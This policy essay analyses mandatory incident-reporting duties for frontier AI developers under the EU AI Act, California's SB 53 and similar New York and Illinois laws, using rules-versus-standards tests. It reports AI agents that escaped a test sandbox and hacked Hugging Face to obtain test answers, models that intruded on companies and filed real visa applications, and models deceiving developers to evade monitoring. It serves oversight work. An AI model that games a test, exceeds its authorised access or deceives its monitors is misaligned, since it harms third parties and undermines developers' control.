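# Mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI developers as a fixed legal rule

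## Who must report AI incidents today, and to whom

Mandatory incident reporting legally requires a company to tell a public authority when something it makes or runs goes seriously wrong. Airlines have had to do this for decades, but the requirement is new for developers of general-purpose AI. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted one for these developers as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, and the White House began to demand reports in October 2026.

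In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed computing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Under California's reporting law, SB 53, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). At a hearing on 10 August, OES official Jonathan Snow testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU. A European Commission official quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the news became public. Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests.

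OpenAI reported the incident to the EU, but whether it had to is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the EU's AI Act required a report, though it may not for future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably fell outside the Act, which exempts testing before a model's release. California officials read their state's law as not requiring a report.

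Drafters of the next such law must decide how much of it to fix in advance. A fixed rule states exactly what a company must do, such as "report within 15 days", while an open standard states an aim, such as reporting "without undue delay", and leaves authorities and courts to apply it case by case. The choice depends partly on what the reports are meant to achieve.

### What the reports are for

The most obvious purpose of incident reporting is early warning. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026). In a worse case those days would matter, because an authority that hears early can alert other possible victims or bring in the police. Under a separate SB 53 rule, a developer must notify law enforcement or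 another suitable authority within a day when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Reports also let governments learn. AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, and Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the reporting duty is meant to close that gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, and rules written too late leave people exposed. It says the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later laws. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that with enough reports, officials could see which safeguards repeatedly fail and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

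According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission lists accountability alongside early warning among the aims of one of the EU's reporting duties. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this record could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that knows this has a reason to write as little as it can.

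California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

A law with one trigger and one deadline will serve some of these aims better than others. A warning is most useful when it is fast, and it can be two lines long. To learn from incidents, an authority wants detailed reports of harmless events as well as harmful ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest that many such reports could arrive later, in periodic batches, with the company's name removed. Penalties need a clearly defined trigger, because a regulator cannot fairly fine a company for missing a duty whose limits are unclear.

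### The terms these laws rely on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators mainly use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. SB 53, as signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much, so its threshold includes smaller models. The company that trains the model is called the developer, or the "provider" in EU law.

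An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The July test was an evaluation of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block its models from high-risk hacking so that it could measure that ability accurately. Internal use means use of a model inside the company, including training and testing, before or without a public release. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their own models before anyone else does, and usually to have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

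Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. For example, OpenAI told its models to solve a hacking exercise, and they attacked another company without being told to. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a person tricks a model into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OpenAI incident would have been a near miss if the company had stopped its models after they left the test environment but before they reached Hugging Face.

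### The laws and whom they bind

The table sets the EU and Californian duties beside the voluntary practices that the US government published in October 2026.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who receives reports | Start date | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
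| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign it | The AI Office | July 2025 | None of its own; Article 55 still applies |
| California SB 53 | Every developer of a frontier model | OES | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| US federal practices | Nobody; developers follow them voluntarily | Three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) | October 2026 | None |

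The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the Office is treated as a reference to the Commission. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

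Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets an open standard for reporting, with no fixed number of days. The fixed deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories accept deadlines that shorten as the harm gets worse, and they keep their incident records for at least five years. Providers that have not signed may show compliance in some other way. OpenAI is a full signatory (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, 2026).

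Behind the duty the Commission has considerable powers. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to test it, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal, as Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, sets out. Its power to fine, according to TNW, also covers providers that supply incomplete information. (Foo gives 7% of turnover as the Act's top fine, but that ceiling belongs to other violations.)

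The AI Act's second reporting duty, in Article 73, is easily confused with the one in Article 55. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning finished applications in sensitive roles such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. They report to the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety in each member state. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants would come under Article 73, whoever trained the model inside it. OpenAI comes under Article 55 because it trains GPT models. The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, while the Code of Practice covers Article 55. Latham & Watkins flags this division for companies designing their reporting procedures.

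The difference matters more since the AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, so it does not affect frontier developers' duty under Article 55, which is in Chapter V. Article 73 is also outside Chapter III, and by White & Case's description its date did not move. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and until they apply, Article 73 probably covers little.

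California's SB 53 requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents, according to the text of the statute reproduced by CounselStack and a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but that threshold defines "large" frontier developers, who have additional duties such as sending OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large frontier developers risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's Attorney General enforces. A small company with a frontier model must therefore report incidents, but apparently faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

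A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, three hundred times California's cap for a single violation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed California's model, and Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define a "critical safety incident", the event a developer must report, identically. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025, developers will report to the state, a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the definition is shared, companies don't have to work with three different reporting triggers, but any flaw in California's wording is also in the other two laws, and an event like the July hack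 could go unreported in all three states.

Arnold and Llerena are as concerned about who receives reports as about what triggers them. A state agency with limited authority may collect reports and do little with them, and states often lack the expertise and political standing to deal with national security threats. Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. By contrast, Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows information sharing with non-EU countries that conclude confidentiality agreements, so the US government could conceivably learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

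### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local noted in September 2026, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models. Its position on incident reporting shifted within days that October. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, while practising on a copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that developers report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage.

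A few days later the task force held its first formal meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In early November Hoefer described the government as still building that process. The demand for reports came from the White House rather than Congress, and Hoefer mentions no penalty for ignoring it, so for now a developer that did so would risk the administration's displeasure more than a fine.

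The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The imagined case above, in which OpenAI catches its models between the test environment and Hugging Face, would probably count as a control incident. A "near miss" is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies have opened channels for reports of both. They also recommend that companies preserve evidence, keep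 tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes before restarting a system.

This is much broader than any of the state laws, but it is voluntary. SB 53 could change that. OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting duty, provided that its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and that it is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, after which failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. Since guidance documents qualify, even a voluntary federal text could become binding on a company that had opted into it.

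## Tests for deciding whether a duty is ready to be fixed in law

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. California's legislature set that deadline in 2025, before any incidents had been reported under the law. In the EU, if a company has not signed the Code of Practice, the Commission will decide after an incident how long the company had to report it, based on what the company knew and did, and a court may then disagree.

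In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to write, because the drafter has to anticipate which cases will arise and decide how to treat them. A standard takes more work to use, because a company must guess how an authority will read it, and the authority must then reason through the case from the beginning. People also tend to follow rules more closely, since they can easily find out what a rule requires.

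Whether lawmakers should fix a duty precisely or leave its wording open depends largely on how often similar cases recur, because they draft a precise rule only once, however many cases it covers. A speed limit is worth setting because millions of drivers are subject to it every day. If a law will govern three unusual disputes in a decade, lawmakers can skip the detailed drafting and leave the wording open.

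### How many incidents a fixed definition needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a precise definition of a reportable incident costs $2 million more to write than a vague one, because the legislature must pay for consultations and technical advice. Suppose it also saves $100,000 in lawyers' and officials' time for each event that the vague one would leave in doubt. The precise definition pays for itself after 20 such events. If new kinds of models make its wording useless after two years, there must be 10 such events a year for it to break even.

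More generally, let C be the extra cost of drafting, s the saving per doubtful case and T the number of years the wording stays useful. A fixed rule saves more than it costs when there are more than C / (s × T) doubtful cases per year. Halving T doubles this threshold. Copying another state's text brings C close to zero, so a state that copies may break even on its first doubtful case. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, and CSIS lists further frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

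It is hard to say whether frontier developers produce ten doubtful cases a year. Only a handful of companies build these models. The publicly known events of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic include the Hugging Face break-in, the intrusions by Anthropic's models at three companies, the 20 incomplete visa applications, and the hijacking of a German wiki, which OpenAI reported to the EU. That makes four cases, or six if the three companies are counted separately.

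The true number of doubtful cases is probably higher, because a case is doubtful whenever a company's lawyers have to consider whether to report, even if they decide against it, and the public hears of few such discussions. Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve. A definition that covered near misses, as the voluntary federal practices do, would also generate many more cases than California's. But the saving also depends on the cases resembling one another, since a definition written with hacking in mind may not help much when a model files a visa application.

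Open standards often become clearer with use, because courts and regulators publish decisions that others can follow. This is less likely with incident reporting, because there are few cases and SB 53 keeps the reports confidential. A developer unsure about its own incident can't look up how OES treated the last one. OpenAI's competitors know how California interprets its law in the July case mainly because an official happened to testify about it.

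A fixed rule can be detailed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when those details are decided. "Report every event in which a model leaves its test environment" is a simple rule, and it would still be a rule with five pages of exceptions. When critics complain that a rule is over-inclusive (it catches harmless events) or under-inclusive (it misses serious ones), the rule may be too simple, and more detail could solve the problem.

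Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, points out that complex rules control behaviour better but take more effort to understand and apply, and that some people will not bother to learn them. The last problem hardly arises for a few large companies with legal departments, but applying the rule is still a burden for them, especially when an engineer and a lawyer have 24 hours to work through the exceptions.

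### When AI rules should become specific

In Kaplow's analysis, a drafter can pay to obtain the knowledge needed for a good rule, but in much of AI safety that knowledge doesn't exist yet. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *From Principles to Rules*. They place legal requirements on a spectrum, from principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to rules that prescribe particular conduct, and judge each requirement separately.

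How specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. If they do match, lawmakers can leave companies more freedom. Schuett and colleagues then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. Their answer depends on who has the expertise, how often the text will need changing, whose interests each body serves and whether the body above it can supervise it.

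They apply these questions to nine safety practices on a British government list from 2023 and conclude that most of the requirements should be abstract. For example, they would not prescribe a detailed method for testing dangerous capabilities, because the science is immature and the best way to draw out a model's abilities differs from model to model. Information sharing, which includes reporting safety and security incidents to government, is an exception, and they think requirements for it "should likely be quite specific". Governments already know roughly which categories of information to request, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague request would make it easy for them to disclose little. Regulators could write the details themselves, since they routinely collect information and industry has less influence over them than over standards bodies.

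This argument is weaker for incidents than for other information. The established practice that Schuett and colleagues cite is the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Every released model can have one, so nobody has to decide when one is called for. Deciding whether an event calls for a report is often the hardest part of incident reporting. Schuett and colleagues also call their framework a coarse tool and say there is substantial uncertainty about where individual practices belong.

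Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to become more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. Regulation can also become less rule-based. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, found them burdensome and insufficient to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island, and shifted towards principles from the 1990s. Their advice for AI depends on several assumptions, among them that regulators know much less than developers and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

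SB 53, passed a year later, makes a similar division. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill set no standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. But the legislature wrote the deadlines for reporting incidents into the statute. The EU also set specific reporting deadlines, but put them in the Code instead.

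### Reporting as a way to gather evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, and asked a group of scholars to advise the state on governing frontier AI. Schuett and colleagues see poor understanding of a risk as a reason to keep a requirement abstract, but the scholars' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treats it as a reason to start collecting incident reports, since these are one way governments come to understand a risk.

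Bommasani and colleagues see several advantages in reporting. Regulators can learn of harms that nobody thought to list beforehand, and companies whose models share a weakness can fix it together. The cost to a company is limited because it arises only when something goes wrong, and the law can require more documentation for more severe incidents. The government's costs should also be modest compared with continuous monitoring, though somebody still has to read and investigate the reports. They cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reporting, which covers far more companies than a frontier AI law would, would cost the federal agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits of that scheme probably far exceed its cost.

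They want the criteria that trigger a report to be broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, but they recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because loose criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Since a list of known harms will miss some of the surprises that make reporting worthwhile, they propose that the agency review the reports it receives and widen the criteria, ideally under its own authority. California has similarly amended its data breach notification law several times as new threats appeared.

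A narrow rule can be revised well only if it produces evidence to review. On OES's reading, SB 53 did not require a report of the July hack, one of the most informative AI incidents of the year. Without a report of such an event, an agency can't learn from its own files that the trigger is too narrow. Here it could learn from the news because the hack became public. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend voluntary reports from users alongside mandatory ones from developers. The agency would then learn of some events outside the definition.

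### Why reporting looks easier to fix than safeguards

A law that fixes a technical safeguard must specify a method or a level of performance, and either can quickly become outdated. To make models refuse dangerous requests, developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues cited new research suggesting that interventions on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A statute requiring the older method would have tied companies to it just as researchers were finding alternatives.

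A reporting duty requires a developer to tell the authority when something goes wrong, but leaves it free to choose how to train, test and protect its model. Lawmakers can therefore require reports of incidents before they know how to prevent them. Mistakes in a reporting law also usually do less harm than mistakes in a law that requires particular safeguards. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, whereas a badly chosen safeguard could block useful work or crowd out a better protection.

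The objection to this argument is that the technical uncertainty returns when a law defines which events must be reported, because for AI that definition relies on concepts researchers haven't settled. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists, among the kinds of conduct relevant to catastrophic risk, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also excludes harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. To apply these phrases, someone must establish what controls the model was under, whether it evaded them or acted within loose instructions, and how much it affected the outcome. The July hack raises all of these questions, since OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had switched off the usual filters.

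Schuett and colleagues' discussion of vulnerability reports, in which outsiders tell a company about flaws in its systems, gives the objection some support. They favour fairly specific requirements for ordinary software flaws, because established programmes already show what works. They find it much less clear what a good reporting structure would look like for flaws peculiar to AI, such as a model leaking private training data in its answers. Incidents probably divide in the same way. Anyone can recognise a death, and a security team can usually recognise a stolen file, but deciding that a developer has lost control of a model takes more judgement.

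The objection is sound for the trigger but not for the rest of the duty. Lawmakers have no reason to leave open who must report, or to whom, just because the meaning of "loss of control" is uncertain. Drafters can also reduce the uncertainty by describing events that people can observe, such as a model gaining access to an outside computer without permission, and leaving the causes for the investigation.

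### The separable parts of a duty

It therefore helps to split a reporting duty into parts and ask about each. There is the obligation itself, meaning who must report and to which authority. There is the trigger, the clock and the contents of the report. Lawmakers can fix each of these at a different level:

- A statute binds everyone it covers, but only the legislature can change it.
- A regulation also binds, and an agency can amend it within the limits that the statute sets.
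- A code, like the EU's, commits only the companies that sign it.
- Guidance explains how an authority reads the law and is usually the easiest to revise.

California's statute sets both what triggers a report and the deadline for filing it. The state asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to key definitions such as "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The legislature would still have to pass those updates, so the wording most likely to need revision is in the statute, where revision is slowest. The EU also defines its trigger in statute, but it can adjust the deadlines in the Code of Practice without amending the AI Act.

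The break-even calculation comes out differently for each part of the duty. A deadline is easy to write because it is mostly a number, and a change in model design doesn't automatically make it obsolete. A trigger is hard to write well and goes out of date sooner, so it must apply to more cases to justify the effort. But the deadline depends on the trigger. If a company must report "within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident" and can't tell whether its event is one, it doesn't know whether it has a deadline. Which level suits each part will depend mostly on how often its wording has to change.

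### Six tests

The six tests below combine Kaplow's economic analysis, the questions Schuett and colleagues pose, and the California advice on reporting. No statute or paper lists them together. A drafter can apply them to the whole duty or to one part of it.

| Test | Question for the drafter | The duty fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear trigger | Would a developer's lawyer and a regulator, given the same facts, agree on whether to report? | They disagree about common kinds of event, or the answer turns on facts that nobody can establish in time |
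| Workable clock | Can the developer tell when its time starts, and write something useful before it ends? | A company can delay the start by not investigating, or the report comes too late for anyone to act |
| Checkable compliance | Could the authority discover a missing report without the developer's help? | Only leaks, journalists or victims would expose one |
| Evidence of benefit | Have reports of this kind led to warnings, repairs or better rules? | Reports pile up and nobody uses them |
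| Durability | Will the wording still pick out the right events in a few years, and if not, who can amend it? | Models change faster than the responsible body can revise the text |
| Tolerable cost of error | What happens when the rule catches a harmless event or misses a serious one? | Either mistake does serious damage before anyone can correct the rule |

The test of a clear trigger comes from Kaplow's point that people follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. Bommasani and colleagues put defining reportable events first among the challenges. Some disagreement about borderline cases is normal and shouldn't count as failing the test. Disagreement about whether developers must report a model breaking into another company's systems is more serious, and legal scholars disagree about whether the AI Act required a report of the July hack.

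One test is whether the duty sets a workable deadline, since Bommasani and colleagues count the fast transmission of information among the main benefits of reporting. A fixed number of days helps only if the law is equally clear about when the count starts. If it starts at "discovery", a company that investigates slowly gets longer to report, unless the law defines what the company should have noticed.

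Schuett and colleagues count easier verification among the advantages of rules. An official compares what the company did with what the rule requires. A reporting rule loses part of this advantage because a company breaks it by failing to report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when the law adds a safe harbour, a promise not to use good-faith reports against those who make them.

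A drafter has to adapt the test for evidence of benefit, which asks whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce the risk, because reporting reduces risk only if someone responds. Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting systems work well when agencies have the staff to review reports and share them with those who can act. The AI laws are too new to provide much evidence for or against a benefit, so most of it has to come from older industries such as aviation.

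Durability is the T in the break-even formula. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules for emerging technologies need frequent updates and that legislatures are usually the slowest to make them. Bommasani and colleagues add that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure a rule uses as well as change its threshold. If training computation stops being a good proxy for capability, raising the threshold won't make it one.

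The test of tolerable error draws on the idea that rules can be over- or under-inclusive. A duty whose trigger is only moderately clear may still be worth fixing in law if the resulting mistakes do little harm. An extra report usually does little harm, although thousands of them could hide the one that matters. A missed report can do much more harm if other companies stay exposed to the same attack.

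Whether a reporting duty is ready to be fixed in law also depends on the penalties for breaking it. A company that faces a heavy fine for misjudging a doubtful case has reason to report everything, or to have its lawyers build an argument for reporting nothing. A drafter who wants to write an uncertain definition into law early can reduce the harm from mistakes by reserving the heaviest fines for companies that knew an event was reportable and concealed it.

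## Defining the incidents that must be reported

A trigger is the legal definition of the events a company must report. California, New York and Illinois share one, the "critical safety incident". The EU's "serious incident" covers more kinds of harm but fits general-purpose models less well.

### California's four kinds of incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

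- Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights, if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- Harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised.
- A developer's or user's loss of control over a frontier model, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
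- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Safety researchers often build tests to elicit deception, and without the exception for evaluations, every test that succeeded could be a reportable incident. The exception covers only those tests, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking ability could still trigger a report. The deception must also be aimed at the developer, so lying to a user or a website doesn't meet the definition. Openly breaking through a control doesn't meet it either, because it involves no deception.

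A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
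- evading the control of its developer or user.

It's unclear how much harm must occur before such a risk has "materialized". Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, and the attack kills ten people. The wording seems to favour a strict reading, on which more than 50 people must be hurt. But a prosecutor could argue that the risk was catastrophic and that the ten deaths resulted from it. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" either, so a developer must interpret these terms itself.

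### How the wording became narrower

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the vetoed bill would have required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by one of four means: a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, the theft, leak or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes; or other grave harms of comparable severity.

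Under SB 1047, an incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt, but the company had to judge whether it had "demonstrably" increased the risk. Lawyers could argue at length about that, for example over whether a rival firm's theft of a model's weights for commercial reasons had increased the risk of mass casualties.

SB 53 originally had a simpler test for some events. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not harm followed. It also covered loss of control that caused injury, financial loss or property damage, and any deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, with no need to show a catastrophic risk.

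By September the legislature had cut all three back to the present wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several amendments addressing opponents' concerns, and described it as limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary from the time, also attributes the "death or bodily injury" condition to the last amendments. As a result, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell California that the weights of even its most capable model have been stolen until someone has been killed or injured.

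The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed in most respects. The July bill counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", so many small thefts by one model could have been added together. The enacted law counts only harm from a single incident. The July bill also covered models that assist in a cyberattack, whereas the enacted law requires the model to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. A hack that does $2 billion in damage therefore appears to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model. However, the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition. A California Legislature analysis of an intermediate version shows that the threshold had already fallen when the bill still sent reports to the Attorney General.

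The July wording was too broad. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee opening a file without permission, and the deception clause could have required a report each time a coding agent hid a failed test from its developer's monitoring software. But the legislature could have excluded the employee's case by dropping "access" and keeping "exfiltration". Requiring an injury excluded the trivial cases, but also thefts that injured no one.

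New York made a similar change after its governor had signed the law. The version she signed on 19 December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event close to those in SB 1047. Those events had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. This definition of a safety incident is clearer than SB 1047's because it separates harm that has happened from evidence of danger.

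On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, along with the threshold of more than 50 people.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also uses California's wording for incidents involving weights and for harm from catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the bill's definitions closely track those of the other two states and calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency from January 2027.

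### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

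Article 3(49) sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, beyond what "serious" implies. In 2024, the OECD defined an "AI incident" by a similar list of harms. It also defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Article 3(49) has no equivalent category.

The Act's definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 applies it to providers of models. A system is a working application, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component of it that makes predictions. A chatbot that harms a user is clearly a system, but if a model does something dangerous in a laboratory before anyone has built a product around it, its provider can argue that no AI system was involved.

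The Code of Practice reduces this problem for companies that sign it. In the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, signatories promise to report when the "involvement of their model" led to harm. Commitment 9 repeats the harms in Article 3(49) and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. The theft of weights is therefore on the Code's list even if it injures nobody.

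The added category has a weak legal basis. It appears among the Code's reporting deadlines, but the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A provider could argue that a cyberattack that caused none of the harms in Article 3(49) was not a serious incident, so the deadline for cyberattacks didn't apply. The opposing argument is probably stronger, because the category would have little purpose if it covered only events that already fell under another heading, and the Code directs signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But a fine depends on Article 55, and a court might not let a voluntary code widen a definition in the Act.

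The table applies five texts to three invented events. California's enacted wording also stands for New York's and Illinois's.

| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights and injure nobody | Yes, if this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Only if it counts as serious harm to property | Yes |
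| Loss of control causes $900 million in damage but no injuries | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if an AI system was involved | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, outside any test, and causes no harm | Only if this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Yes | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No |

### Harm or danger of harm

A trigger based on harm is easier to apply and better suited to heavy penalties, because a company and a regulator will usually agree on whether someone died. But it does little for early warning. If a frontier model helps to kill more than 50 people, California is unlikely to first learn of the deaths from a report that arrives two weeks later. The report could still help officials understand how the model contributed.

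A trigger based on danger produces earlier reports, but it requires someone to estimate the risk. The developer knows the most about the event and has the strongest reason to underestimate it. SB 1047, the first New York act and California's deception clause all depend on a developer concluding that its own model has become more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that records this conclusion creates evidence against itself.

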